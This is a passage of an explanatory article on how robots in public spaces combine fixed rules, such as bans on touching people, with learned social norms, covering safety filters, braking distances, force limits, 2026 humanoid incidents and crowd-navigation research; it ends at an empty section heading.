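# Combining fixed prohibitions with learned social norms in robots operating in public spaces

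## Fixed rules and learned norms in a robot's control system

Public robots are machines that move by themselves through places open to anyone, such as pavements, shopping centres, stations and museums. Delivery robots carry groceries and parcels, guide robots lead visitors or blind pedestrians, cleaning robots scrub floors while the building is open, security robots patrol, and humanoids dance or greet customers at events. Most people near such a robot are bystanders who never chose to use it, and the operator (the company or institution that runs the robot there) knows almost nothing about them.

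Two kinds of rule govern how these robots behave around bystanders. A fixed prohibition is a rule that people write and the robot's learning cannot change, such as "do not drive into a person". A learned norm is a pattern of acceptable behaviour that the robot's software infers from human demonstrations, ratings, comparisons or instructions, such as how much space to give someone or when to wait at a doorway. Cars get much of this guidance from traffic law and lane markings, but pavement robots mostly do not. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, a dataset of robots and crowds from five countries, point out that conventions such as how close is "too close" are implicit, vary from place to place and are rarely written down. Engineers therefore have to build both kinds of rule into one machine and decide what it does when they conflict. The ban on touching people is the hardest case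 because it sounds absolute, yet whether contact is acceptable depends on crowding, purpose, consent and culture.

### One decision, from camera to wheels

Suppose a delivery robot is rolling along a wide pavement at 5 km/h, and a woman ten metres ahead is walking towards it at the same speed. They will meet in under four seconds. In that time the robot's software repeats the same chain of steps many times.

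A robot's control system starts with perception. Cameras and laser scanners supply images and distances, which software turns into a list of objects, such as people and bins, with their positions and speeds. *Vision-based Perception System for Automated Delivery Robot-Pedestrians Interactions* (2025) describes a system that detects and tracks pedestrians with consistent results in moderately crowded scenes. The paper leaves the next step, working out what those pedestrians intend to do, largely to future work. This step, called prediction, estimates where each person will be over the next few seconds. Older systems assumed that everyone keeps walking at a constant velocity, while newer ones learn from recordings of real pedestrians.

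The planner then proposes the robot's next path or action. Some planners are policies learned directly through training. A policy specifies an action for every situation. Training usually needs a reward, a number that scores how good an outcome was. According to Marpally and colleagues, predictions of where people will walk typically enter the planner as costs or rewards, and most learned norms take this form.

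Designers can also write rules into the planner as hard or soft constraints. A hard constraint is a condition that every permitted action must meet, whatever the robot would gain by breaking it. For example, a lift will not move with its doors open. A soft constraint adds a penalty for each violation, which a large enough gain can outweigh.

In a hypothetical example, one path past the woman takes 8 seconds and comes within 0.3 m of her, while another takes 12 seconds and stays 0.9 m away. If a soft constraint adds a 3-second penalty for coming closer than 0.5 m, the close path totals 11 seconds and the robot takes it. With a 5-second penalty, the close path totals 13 seconds and the robot takes the wider one. But if roadworks lengthen the wider path to 14 seconds, the robot takes the close path again. A hard constraint at 0.5 m excludes the close path before the robot compares totals.

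The planner sends each proposed action to the safety filter, which passes, changes or blocks it according to fixed rules. A typical rule sets a minimum clearance, or free distance, between the robot's body and the nearest person. If the proposed path would bring the robot too close to the woman, the filter slows or stops the robot, however highly the planner scored that path. A command reaches the motors only after this check, and a last fixed limit there may cap speed or force. Everyday appliances also contain prohibitions at this level. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle gives the example of an iron that switches itself off after a set time, and calls such features the simplest form of machine morality.

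A rule in the filter is only as good as the perception that feeds it. *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design* (Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves, 2025) draws on several field studies of delivery robots and driverless shuttle buses, which typically stop when they detect an obstacle inside a "safety bubble" around them. The stopping rule worked as designed, but autumn leaves blowing in the wind can count as obstacles. Grass at the kerb stopped the buses so often that the safety drivers on board tore it out by hand, and they now carry clippers.

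Not every robot keeps the stages separate. In *Walk With Me* (2026), a system for deliveries and for guiding blind pedestrians, a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together) interprets the user's request and decides whether to stop at a crossing, while a second learned model steers around people. The ban on crossing against the light is a plain prohibition, but here a learned model applies it. The paper reports that such models can give different answers when the outdoor view is ambiguous.

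### Why norms are hard to program

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or avoid some action in some context, provided that enough people in a community follow it and demand it of one another. This mutual demand separates norms from habits. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody insists that others do the same, so it is a widespread preference. Queueing for the coffee is a norm because people do expect it of each other. Software that only counts what customers do in a café would find both regularities but could hardly tell them apart.

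Norms in this sense include prescriptions, permissions and prohibitions. "Don't push in" is both a social norm and a prohibition, but it becomes a fixed prohibition only when an engineer writes it down where the learning software can't change it.

The first difficulty is that norms depend on context. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied to everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named belonged to only one scene. They call this initial research, so the exact figure is tentative, but it fits ordinary experience. A robot that has learned to behave in a library has learned little about how to behave in a station. The problem is smaller for a robot with one job in one kind of place, which, as Malle notes in an earlier Robohub article, needs far fewer norms than a person does.

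Norms also vary in strength. English terms for them range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and people largely agree on the order of such terms. Malle and colleagues propose to represent this strength as a number, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed, with an interval around it to show the uncertainty of the estimate. When two norms conflict, a robot needs such a number to work out which violation is less serious. People also agree on some norms more than others. Among the eight norms that participants named most often for a scene, agreement ranged from 94% for the first to 21% for the eighth.

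A ban on touching is hard to learn mainly because people seldom state their norms. Signs are rare and spoken instructions may be rarer, so a robot has to learn from what people do, what happens as a result and how others react. Prohibitions leave poor evidence of all three kinds. Someone who obeys one does nothing that a camera could record, and nobody praises them for it. Disapproval would be informative, but people express it less often in communities where almost everyone complies, and those are the communities where one would want to train a robot. A robot could also learn from its own violations, but only by bumping into people. The training data for "do not touch strangers" therefore mostly show nothing happening, which seems the best single reason to write that rule by hand.

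Malle and colleagues add that with most learning methods, a robot acquires behaviour but not norms. The trained system can produce the highest-scoring action, but it cannot identify which norm the action serves or detect conflicts between norms. They mention a few algorithms that do learn explicit norms and recommend a "hybrid" in which people supply a starting set of legal, moral and social norms, and the robot extends and updates it.

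Part of this 2019 analysis is out of date. It describes complex social scenes as beyond what machines can recognize, but vision-language models can now assess street crossings, though unevenly. Models that learn from text also have a source of norms the paper did not consider, because people write about what one must not do. Neither development gives a robot a reliable measure of how strongly people on a particular pavement hold a particular norm.

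### Which principles can become limits

A more practical way to divide good behaviour is to ask which parts an engineer could compare with a threshold while the robot is moving. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2025) defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, and perhaps better. It divides this definition into eight principles. The paper describes physical safety as arguably measurable, politeness as often needing human judges, and comfort as usually a matter of how people react. The other five principles can be sorted by the same test.

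| Principle | What it asks of the robot | What a written limit can capture |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Harm no people, robots or surroundings | Collisions, minimum distance, time to collision |
| Comfort | Cause no annoyance or stress | Stand-ins only, such as speed, jerky motion and distance |
| Legibility | Move so that others can infer its goal | A duty to signal a turn, though not whether anyone understood |
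| Politeness | Be considerate; do not cut people off | Very little without human ratings |
| Social competency | Follow local conventions | Known conventions, such as which side to keep to |
| Understanding other agents | Predict and accommodate what others do | Almost nothing; this is a skill |
| Proactivity | Take the initiative to prevent or resolve a deadlock | A timer can detect the deadlock but not end it |
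| Contextual appropriateness | Weigh the other principles to suit the situation | Nothing directly; it determines what the other limits should be |

Francis and colleagues recommend recording, among other things, the robot's smallest distance to a human, the shortest time to collision if everyone kept moving in a straight line, and the robot's speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). They also recommend measuring the share of a route that the robot spends closer to people than some threshold, often 0.5 m. This is just beyond the "intimate" distance in their illustration, which ends at 0.45 m; "personal" distance extends to 1.2 m. But they warn that hand-made measures often fail to capture the quality they stand for, and that a good value depends heavily on task and place. A delivery robot should arguably stay further from people than a guide robot, and a closer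 pass becomes acceptable in a narrow corridor.

Francis and colleagues write that their first seven principles can serve as extra objectives for the robot to optimise, with context determining how much each one counts. Taken literally, this makes safety a soft constraint, one term in a sum that a large enough gain in speed could outweigh. They probably don't intend this, since they call for safety layers or human monitors whenever researchers test a robot among people. But under this formal model, a designer who wants to rule out contact with people has to take contact out of the sum and enforce the ban separately.

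### Why designers want both kinds of rule

Engineers can read a fixed rule, testers can run a thousand simulated encounters to look for one in which the clearance fell below the limit, and investigators can check after an accident whether the filter did what its specification required. The weakness of a fixed rule is that someone has to write it before the robot meets real street conditions. Pelikan and colleagues describe shuttle buses that kept blocking the road near a school while parents were dropping off their children, and got honked at, until the operators moved the start of service to after the morning rush. On a campus, students set up an information booth on the buses' painted lane. Two people chatting in the middle of the street were enough to hold up a bus. More rules would have covered some of these cases, but nobody can list every case in advance. Even a sensible minimum distance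 can leave a robot stuck in a dense crowd.

Learned norms handle variety better than fixed rules because developers don't have to foresee each case, only collect examples similar to it. But when a scene is unlike those examples, the robot may give no sign of it, since a model can produce a path in the same format as for a familiar scene. Marpally and colleagues found in their own benchmark that models predicting pedestrians' movements, mostly trained on narrow data, generalize poorly to other cultures and places. A record without accidents is also weaker evidence of safety than one would hope, whatever kind of software the robot uses. Participants at the symposium that led to the work of Francis and colleagues recalled several robots that had operated around their developers for a long time without accidents, then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing,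 to keep out of the robots' way.

### A wheelchair on a narrow pavement

In an invented case, a delivery robot 0.6 m wide travels along a pavement 1.5 m wide, with a wall on one side and a busy road on the other. A person in a wheelchair 0.7 m wide comes the other way. The robot's safety filter enforces one fixed rule, a minimum clearance of 0.5 m. The robot's width is plausible enough. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) simulates delivery robots 0.54 m wide, although that width is the simulation software's default for an adult man, not a measurement of a robot.

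With the robot against the wall and the wheelchair at the edge of the kerb, the free space between them is 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.2 m, which is 0.3 m less than the rule requires. The pavement would have to be 1.8 m wide for the robot to pass. A better planner would not help, because every path past the wheelchair breaks the rule and the filter blocks it.

A planner that had learned from people might well propose passing anyway, because pedestrians in a tight spot slow down, perhaps say "excuse me", and pass closer than they would elsewhere. If the robot stops instead, it leaves 0.9 m of pavement, so the wheelchair user can still only pass with the same 0.2 m gap, beside the traffic. Reversing might work if nobody is walking behind the robot. Each option leaves someone worse off, and the rule "keep 0.5 m away" does not specify who that should be.

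## Turning "do not touch people" into a rule a machine can check

The designers want the robot to touch nobody, and the 0.5 m limit that stopped it in front of the wheelchair is a proxy for that goal. A safety filter can only enforce conditions it can compute from sensor readings, and "do not touch people" covers at least four such conditions, so the designers cannot simply write the goal into the filter in place of a distance.

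Suppose a man looking at his phone walks into a delivery robot that has been standing at a kerb for half a minute. Whether the robot has broken its ban on contact depends on which version of the ban the engineers wrote.

| Version of the ban | The man with the phone | What the robot has to sense | Can the robot guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact at all | Broken | Everyone nearby, in all directions, and what they will do next | No, because people can walk into it |
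| No contact while the robot is moving | Kept | Its own speed, and the distance to anyone who could reach it before it stops | Yes, if its assumptions about people, brakes and sensors hold |
| No contact above a force or pressure limit | Probably kept, depending on how hard he hits it | Force at the point of contact, through joint sensors, motor current or a touch-sensitive bumper | Only for its own share of the impact, through low speed, low weight and padding |
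| No contact that the robot initiates | Kept | How both parties moved just before they touched | Only after someone has defined "initiates" |

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) point out that a requirement such as "a robot should not collide with obstacles" leaves room for interpretation. A reader could take it to permit collisions whenever the alternative is worse. They instead write their requirements as logical formulas, which a theorem prover can check against a model of the robot.

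The ban on contact that the robot initiates comes closest to how people assign blame, but it is the hardest to compute. If a robot moving at 0.5 m/s and a pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s collide head-on in a corridor, the robot contributed 28% of the closing speed. Any threshold for calling that "initiating" would be arbitrary. Mitsch and colleagues offer a cruder convention called passive orientation safety. The robot is responsible for collisions at its front and sides, while whoever runs into it from behind is responsible for that collision, much as in rear-end car crashes. This convention suits an investigator with a recording better than a filter, which has to act before contact.

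### How far away the robot has to react

A robot travelling at speed v keeps going for a reaction time t while its sensors and software register a person. It then brakes with deceleration a. Before it stands still it covers the distance

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking at 2 m/s², the robot rolls 0.30 m before the brakes engage and 0.56 m afterwards, a total of 0.86 m in 0.95 s. Someone walking towards it at 1.3 m/s covers another 1.24 m in that time, so the robot has to start reacting when the two are at least 2.1 m apart. If it waited until the gap was 0.5 m, they would meet before the brakes engaged.

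The result is sensitive to every number in it, as a few variations on the same assumed values show.

| Situation | Robot travels | Person travels | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at 1.5 m/s, person walking at 1.3 m/s | 0.86 m | 1.24 m | 2.1 m |
| The same, with the robot at half speed | 0.29 m | 0.75 m | 1.0 m |
| The same as the top row, on a wet surface that halves the braking | 1.43 m | 2.21 m | 3.6 m |
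| The same as the top row, with a child running at 3 m/s | 0.86 m | 2.85 m | 3.7 m |

In the top row, the person accounts for more of the gap than the robot does, so the gap depends heavily on a guess about how fast strangers walk. *OF-VO* (2020), a navigation method for robots with inexpensive sensors, uses 1.5 m/s as the average pedestrian speed. An average is reasonable for planning a path but not for a guarantee, because many people walk faster than average and some run.

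The formula also gives the robot's maximum speed for a given visible distance. If a doorway hides people until they are 1 m away, the robot has to pass it at no more than about 0.7 m/s. A fixed clearance such as 0.5 m cannot account for this, so a filter meant to prevent contact needs a clearance that increases as the robot moves faster or sees less.

### Standing still at the moment of contact

Braking in time would not have prevented the contact at the kerb, because the robot had already stopped when the man walked into it. It could have tried to dodge, but a person can corner a robot, and on a crowded pavement it may dodge into someone else. No robot that shares a space with people can guarantee that it will avoid all contact with them, but it can guarantee, under stated assumptions, that it will not be moving when contact happens. Roboticists call this passive safety, or passive motion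 safety.

The usual method is to avoid inevitable collision states, a term used in *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) and other work for situations in which the robot will collide whatever it does next. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s with a wall 0.8 m ahead and no room to swerve is already in one, since it needs 0.86 m to stop. To avoid these states, the software checks at every step whether the robot could carry out the proposed action and still brake to a standstill before anyone could reach it. If not, the robot brakes at once. It can always stop in time because its previous action passed the same check.

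Mitsch and colleagues proved that controllers of this kind are passively safe. They assume a known upper bound on the speed of people and other obstacles, but let them move in any direction. Their models include the robot's reaction delay, and they extended the proofs to sensors and motors with bounded errors. The bounds are symbols, so the proof holds for whatever values an engineer puts in. Because a robot that never moves is also passively safe, they separately proved that a robot under these restrictions can still reach its waypoints and get through intersections.

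Passive safety does not restrict where the robot stops. Mitsch and colleagues write that it allows a robot to "go kamikaze" by halting where others can no longer avoid it. For example, a cyclist travelling at 5 m/s who takes 1 s to react and then brakes at 3 m/s² needs 9.2 m to stop. If a robot rolls into the cycle lane and halts 4 m in front of her, it has still met the requirement when she hits it. (It has also obeyed a ban on initiating contact, if "initiating" means moving into the other party.) Their stronger requirement, passive friendly safety, obliges the robot to leave others enough room to stop as well. This also requires assuming a minimum for how hard the other party can brake and a maximum for how long they take to react, neither of which a robot can measure for a stranger.

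Robot navigation systems rely on people making way, and simulations show how often a robot can end up in a collision when nobody does. In *TASC* (2026), which trains a service robot to steer through crowds, the simulated pedestrians walk into the robot even when it has stopped. With ten pedestrians around, the system had a collision rate of 17.4%. The training probably explains part of this, because it penalised running out of time as heavily as a collision and so discouraged waiting. *TASC* calls a temporary stop the safer failure among real people, but concludes that "a stop rule alone is not enough" and that keeping collisions down while still making progress takes both an explicit constraint and more realistic simulated pedestrians. Real pedestrians mostly step around a stationary object, so the 17.4% figure is a poor guide to collision rates on pavements.

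Passive safety also depends on the robot being able to stand still. A wheeled robot with its brakes on stays where it is, but a two-legged robot halfway through a kick may fall over if its motors freeze, and it would still be moving if it hit someone. Falls are not rare in demonstrations. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) describes a Unitree H2-X that stumbled during a side flip in Hangzhou on 22 October and lost part of a leg, and a dancing humanoid that tripped over a step in Shenzhen in May, recovered, and then fell in the same spot. The clear space around a humanoid therefore has to extend at least the length of its body.

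### Limits on force and pressure

Because people will bump into robots and assumptions will sometimes fail, engineers also limit how hard a contact can be. The best-known limits come from factories, where ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people without a fence, set a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each region of the body. The face tolerates much less than the thigh. A designer has to check both force and pressure, because the same force produces more pressure over a smaller area. A push of 100 N produces 5 N/cm² through a padded panel of 20 cm², but 100 N/cm² through a 1 cm² corner. The specification also sets separate limits for a brief knock, from which the body can recoil, and for clamping, where a wall or table holds the body in place.

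According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the 2025 revision of the standard absorbed ISO/TS 15066 after nearly eight years of work. The contact limits are now in the standard's second part, ISO 10218-2:2025, which covers complete robot applications and emphasizes risk assessment.

Sensing alone can't keep a robot within a force limit, because joint sensors and touch-sensitive covers register a contact only after the robot has started pushing into the person's body. Designers have to meet the limit through the robot's speed, weight and padding. If a robot of mass m moving at speed v comes to rest while its padding compresses by a distance s, the average force is mv²/(2s). A 35 kg robot with 2 cm of give that hits someone standing with their back to a wall exerts an average of almost 2,000 N at 1.5 m/s, and 79 N at 0.3 m/s.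 The peak force is higher than the average, and a person who can step back receives less. Since force rises with the square of speed, a force limit for a moving robot becomes a speed limit in most practical cases.

Limits made for workers fit the public badly because they are based on adults of working age and set around the point where contact starts to hurt. Children are lighter and shorter and have softer bones. A bumper 1 m above the ground meets an adult at the hip but a five-year-old in the face, so a limit chosen for the hip is wrong for small children. For frail people, the pain threshold is the wrong measure, because a push that doesn't hurt can still make them fall and injure themselves on the pavement. Workers also know that the robot is there, have usually had some training and can report a problem to a supervisor, none of which is true of bystanders.

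The standard is not meant to cover them. In a comment under The Robot Report's article, a reader named Akshay Chalana writes that humanoids can now count as industrial robots, but that the standard does not address the hazards of their moving around or apply to service, healthcare or household uses. A reader's comment is weak evidence, but the standard's subject makes the restriction to industrial settings clear. Service robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482.

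### People the robot does not detect

The braking calculation starts when the robot detects a person. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for steering through crowds, defines a set of all the pedestrians who are physically present and matter for safety, and a subset of those the robot is currently tracking. The paper counts a violation whenever the robot gets too close to anyone in the full set, but the controller can act only on the people it tracks, so any guarantee it provides covers only them.

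People can drop out of the tracked set for ordinary reasons. *OF-VO* describes one such reason, which is that a camera usually has a narrower field of view than a laser scanner, so a pedestrian at the robot's side may show up as a distance reading without the image the software needs to estimate their speed. The method then restricts the robot's velocity as if anyone outside the camera's view might be walking at 1.5 m/s. A child behind a pushchair is a harder case because neither sensor detects them, and a scanner that sweeps a single horizontal plane misses anything below that plane.

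Detection rates can make this problem look smaller than it is, because a detector that misses a person in one image is usually more likely to miss them in the next. A pushchair that hides a child in one image also hides them in the next ten, and a detector that doesn't recognise someone bent over to tie a shoelace will keep missing them until they stand up. If misses were independent, a detector that finds a person in 99% of images would have a one in a million chance of missing them three times in a row, but the actual chance is usually higher.

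A cautious designer can make the robot stop for everything it cannot identify, but then it also stops for leaves and grass, as the shuttle buses did. Making the robot miss fewer people also makes it stop needlessly more often, which puts more pressure on the operator to turn the sensitivity down.

### What ten thousand uneventful encounters show

If a manufacturer reports that its robot passed 10,000 people in trials without touching one, the true chance of contact per encounter could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If that chance is p, the chance of seeing no contact in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit, which is about 3/n (the rule of three). If the robot had touched one person, the limit would rise only to about 4.7 in 10,000.

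A contact rate of three in 10,000 may be acceptable for a light brush against a coat. But at that rate, a robot that passes 500 people a day would touch someone about once a week, and a fleet of a hundred would do so about 15 times a day. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but we can't tell from the trial. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million encounters without contact, and that count may no longer apply after a software update that changes the robot's behaviour.

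The calculation also overstates what the trial shows, because it treats the encounters as independent samples of the people and places the robot will meet later. Ten thousand encounters with office workers at lunchtime are weak evidence of how safe the robot would be in a primary school at three o'clock. Francis and colleagues collected accounts of developers who had learned to keep out of their robots' way, and a trial with those developers would have produced an excellent record.

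Mitsch and colleagues contrast proof with testing and simulation, which can reveal faults but cannot show that there are none, because they cover only the scenarios that somebody ran. A proof covers every possible run of the model, but it can't show that the model is realistic. A robot with a proof of passive safety therefore still needs trials. The most useful ones would try to break the proof's assumptions about how fast people move, how well the brakes grip in the rain, and who goes undetected. Counting contacts alone will reveal errors in these assumptions slowly.

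### The humanoid incidents of 2026

During 2026, humanoid robots that were dancing or doing martial arts hit, kicked or grabbed people at a series of public events, mostly in China. Where any facts are known, they point to ordinary causes, although the press often asked whether the robot had gone rogue.

On 21 March, a robot performing inside a cordoned-off area in Shaanxi province hit a boy in the face with its outstretched arms as it swung them. NDTV (2026) reports that handlers moved in to pull the robot away while it continued its programmed routine. According to Mint, it had approached the audience before it spun round and struck him. Neither report gives a cause. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* attributes the blow to a failure to detect the child, but this explanation comes from an AI-generated summary and should be treated as unconfirmed.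 The robot's model is also unconfirmed, and NDTV says only that it is believed to be a Unitree G1.

On 1 June a robot giving a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, kicked a boy in the abdomen. His mother said he was not seriously hurt. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* records that children stood close by without clear barriers and that the exact cause has not been established. The China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) report *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) describes an earlier case, in February, at a shopping centre in Chengdu. A humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its preset path, moved towards the crowd and knocked down an elderly spectator, who suffered soft-tissue bruising.

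The worst injury happened in Xiangyang, Hubei province, on 12 November 2025 and drew wide attention in August 2026, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026). A five-year-old was watching a show at a science museum with her kindergarten class when the robot moved forward and kicked her in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. A staff member was steering the robot by remote control and, according to a museum official, misjudged the safe distance and operated it wrongly. This explanation is the clearest in the series, and it involves no decision by the robot.

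In the April case, a humanoid performing a dance routine at a sports meet at Xi'an Eurasia University turned to a student, moved toward her and hugged her until staff separated them (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*). She was unhurt. *Robot's Unexpected Hug Sparks AI Safety Debate In China* (Rediff, 2026) reports that a university employee blamed a malfunction of the AI program, while the supplier blamed radio interference from drones. Neither party has published evidence. Gao Huan, a researcher at Chongqing Normal University, said the more important question was why the robot could still reach a person after it had begun to behave abnormally.

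None of the reports on these cases states whether the robot had a software rule against contact, or whether such a rule was switched on. Video of the Shaanxi robot suggests that hitting someone did not trigger a stop. A filter placed just before the motors would in principle check a scripted dance step or a remote command like any other proposed action, but it probably could not act in time. A foot swinging at an assumed 5 m/s travels 1 m in the 0.2 s that the robot needs to react. To prevent a kick from hitting someone, a contact rule must therefore ensure that people are out of reach before the kick starts.

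Some venues enforce such a rule through their staff. An amusement park manager, identified by China Newsweek under the pseudonym Huang Nan, said that his park forbids large, fast movements while a robot interacts with children, assigns an operator and a safety attendant to each show, and clears people away before any big move. He said that in Xiangyang there was no barrier, cordon or attendant. He also said that the industry has no common standard, so these precautions depend on each venue's self-discipline.

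The incidents continued into the autumn. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* describes a robot that kicked the remote control out of its operator's hands. He retrieved it and regained control, and nobody has announced a cause. A robot can knock away an emergency stop that a person holds within its reach. In Medellín, the Colombian streamer Westcol put on music to show that his new humanoid could dance, and it knocked him to the floor from behind. Infobae's *Robot de Westcol para ‘Stream Fighters 5’ lo golpeó por la espalda* (2026) reports that the robot was running preloaded commands and had not malfunctioned. If so, it followed its instructions, which took no account of where he was standing.

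In a different kind of case, in Cologne on 10 October, a humanoid about 4 feet tall allegedly groped a 16-year-old girl in the street while its owner and a companion livestreamed. CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police* reports that investigators did not yet know whether someone had steered the robot, programmed its movements in advance or left it to act on its own. One of those involved claimed that it had bumped into a woman by accident. No charges had been filed at the time. German law on sexual harassment generally requires physical contact between people, so the police were investigating a sexually motivated insult instead. A contact ban is meant to prevent touches like this one and hugs like the one in Xi'an, which could stay below every force limit in the factory standard.

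## When touching people is unavoidable, useful or agreed to

A ban on touch strict enough to forbid an unwanted hug gives poor results in some situations, because it also forbids contact that people would accept or even ask for. On a packed station platform, a robot may have no route that avoids brushing against people. A nursing robot can't wash a patient's arm without touching it, and a museum visitor may hold out a hand for a robot to shake.

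### Why robots freeze in crowds

A robot that must never touch anyone looks for a path clear of everyone it might meet. In a dense crowd it often finds none and stops, although a person would get through without much trouble. Trautman and Krause described this "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010).

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains how a robot can fail to find a path through a crowd. A simple planner predicts each pedestrian's movement separately. Its predictions become less certain the further ahead they go, so the area where each person might be keeps growing. In an invented example, people walk about at random with one person for every two square metres, and the radius of each uncertain area grows by 0.3 m per second. These areas cover about 13% of the floor one second ahead and about 90% four seconds ahead, when the uncovered floor is unlikely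 to form a path.

Some researchers have built more accurate models of how individuals walk, while others have capped the uncertainty in predictions, since the robot will replan a moment later anyway. Both methods help a robot avoid freezing in a sparse crowd, but Trautman shows that it can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will be. Suppose four people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder. They would shift a little to let someone through, but only when someone approaches, and a planner that predicts each person separately can't represent this. The robot has to go around the whole group. In one cafeteria run, a robot trying to make way for people hit the wall.

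Trautman's planner predicts the paths of the robot and the pedestrians together, on the assumption that everyone makes some room. He tested it against other planners in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. At close to one person per square metre, it did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often as Trautman's, and a widely used reactive method was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. Cameras above the hall tracked the diners, but a robot on a pavement doesn't have that help.

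Other methods try to prevent freezing without allowing contact. *Frozone* (2020) predicts the zones where a robot would get stuck or obstruct people, and steers around them. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) notes that a dense crowd can also hide the landmarks a robot uses to locate itself. Pierce (2025), in *A Mobile Robot Safely Navigates Crowds*, describes a robot from the Technical University of Munich that predicts people's movements so it can cross a crowd without hesitating.

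Avoiding contact is not enough to make a robot pleasant to walk past. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, steered a wheeled robot with virtual forces that push it away from pedestrians and pull it towards its goal. Making the forces depend on the time left before a collision improved pedestrians' comfort but slowed the robot down. People rated both versions as less comfortable than a remote-controlled robot, apparently because the remote-controlled robot moved more smoothly.

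When someone steps out from behind a pillar, or a crowd is too dense to make room, even a robot with a cooperative planner must choose between stopping and touching someone.

### Stopping in a moving crowd

Freezing can be dangerous as well as a nuisance, because a robot that stops to avoid one contact can cause a worse one. Suppose a robot is moving with a crowd at 1.3 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² because someone has cut in front of it. A pedestrian following 0.6 m behind at the same speed reaches its back 0.8 s after the braking starts. If the robot is knee-high and the pedestrian is looking ahead, they may trip over it, and the people behind have little time to avoid them both.

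Paez-Granados, Gupta and Billard (2022), in *Unfreezing Social Navigation*, and Morgenstein, Jiao and Sentis (2023), in *Learning Contact-based Navigation in Crowds*, argue that stopping can do more harm than a light bump. Neither paper counts falls caused by stopped robots, so how often this happens remains a matter of judgement. It probably depends on how crowded the space is. People on a half-empty pavement walk around a stopped robot, but people in a crowd leaving a stadium may not see it until they reach it.

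### Sliding past a person after contact

Paez-Granados and his co-authors built a controller that lets a robot keep moving after it has touched someone. They tried it on Qolo, a powered vehicle that carries people with impaired legs in a standing position. A curved plastic bumper at the front rests on padding and a force sensor. When someone hits the bumper, the padding absorbs part of the impact. The software then uses the size and twist of the force to work out where the contact is.

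The controller then splits the planned velocity into two parts. It keeps the part that runs along the person's body, so the robot can slide past. It replaces the part that points into the person with a correction based on how far the measured force is from a set limit. If the force is too high, the robot yields. If the planned path leads away from the person, the robot breaks contact.

This calculation runs 200 times a second and treats the robot as if it weighed only 2 kg, so the robot gives way easily. Without damping, each newton above the limit changes the commanded speed by 1/(200 × 2) = 0.0025 m/s per step. A push 20 N above the limit would change it by 0.5 m/s in 0.05 seconds.

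The real robot was slower. The researchers drove the 45 kg robot into a standing person at four speeds between 0.5 and 1.25 m/s, with the force limit set at 45 N, roughly the weight of a 4.6 kg bag. The average contact force was between 43 and 53 N, close to the limit. But the first impact peaked above 150 N in most cases, and the controller took about a second to settle at speeds up to 1 m/s and 1.8 s at the highest speed, so the software controls only the push that follows the impact. The paper gives 130 N as the average pain threshold for the lower leg, though comparing the peak with this figure is rough because the factory limits treat a brief knock and steady pressure differently.

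Only the authors volunteered to be hit, and they expected it. The controller also assumes a single point of contact and some free space to slide into, and both assumptions fail when a robot is wedged between two people.

In *Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation* (2022), Paez-Granados, He and colleagues tested the robot Qolo at a farmers' market and a Christmas market in Lausanne, with a safety operator on board. Over 110 trials and more than 5 km, in crowds of up to about one person per square metre, they recorded seven contacts, or roughly one every 800 m. They found three likely causes: some pedestrians accelerated faster than the robot could, the robot couldn't move sideways, and the detector missed people standing close to other obstacles.

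These trials provide only limited evidence about sliding. In five of the seven contacts, the robot touched a bystander and the operator or a supervisor pressed the emergency stop, so it never slid past anyone. The other two contacts were with a pedestrian's shopping trolley, and the force stayed too low to trigger a noticeable response. Most of the trials also took place in thin crowds. In those the researchers used to compare controllers, the average density around the robot was about one person per 8 m², which usually leaves a robot enough room to get through without touching anyone.

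The paper reports no "incidents" and describes all seven contacts as within safe limits. Under a ban on any contact, five of the seven would be violations, or all seven if a shopping trolley counts as part of the person pushing it. Two of the authors hold patents on Qolo and shares in the company behind it, which is a reason to want an independent trial before accepting the paper's count of zero.

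Besides the problem of safe contact, the robot sometimes drove into the middle of a queue or entered a shop in the wrong direction. When a person chose the direction and the software only helped avoid obstacles, most runs went smoothly and bystanders often didn't notice the robot.

### Learning how much contact to allow

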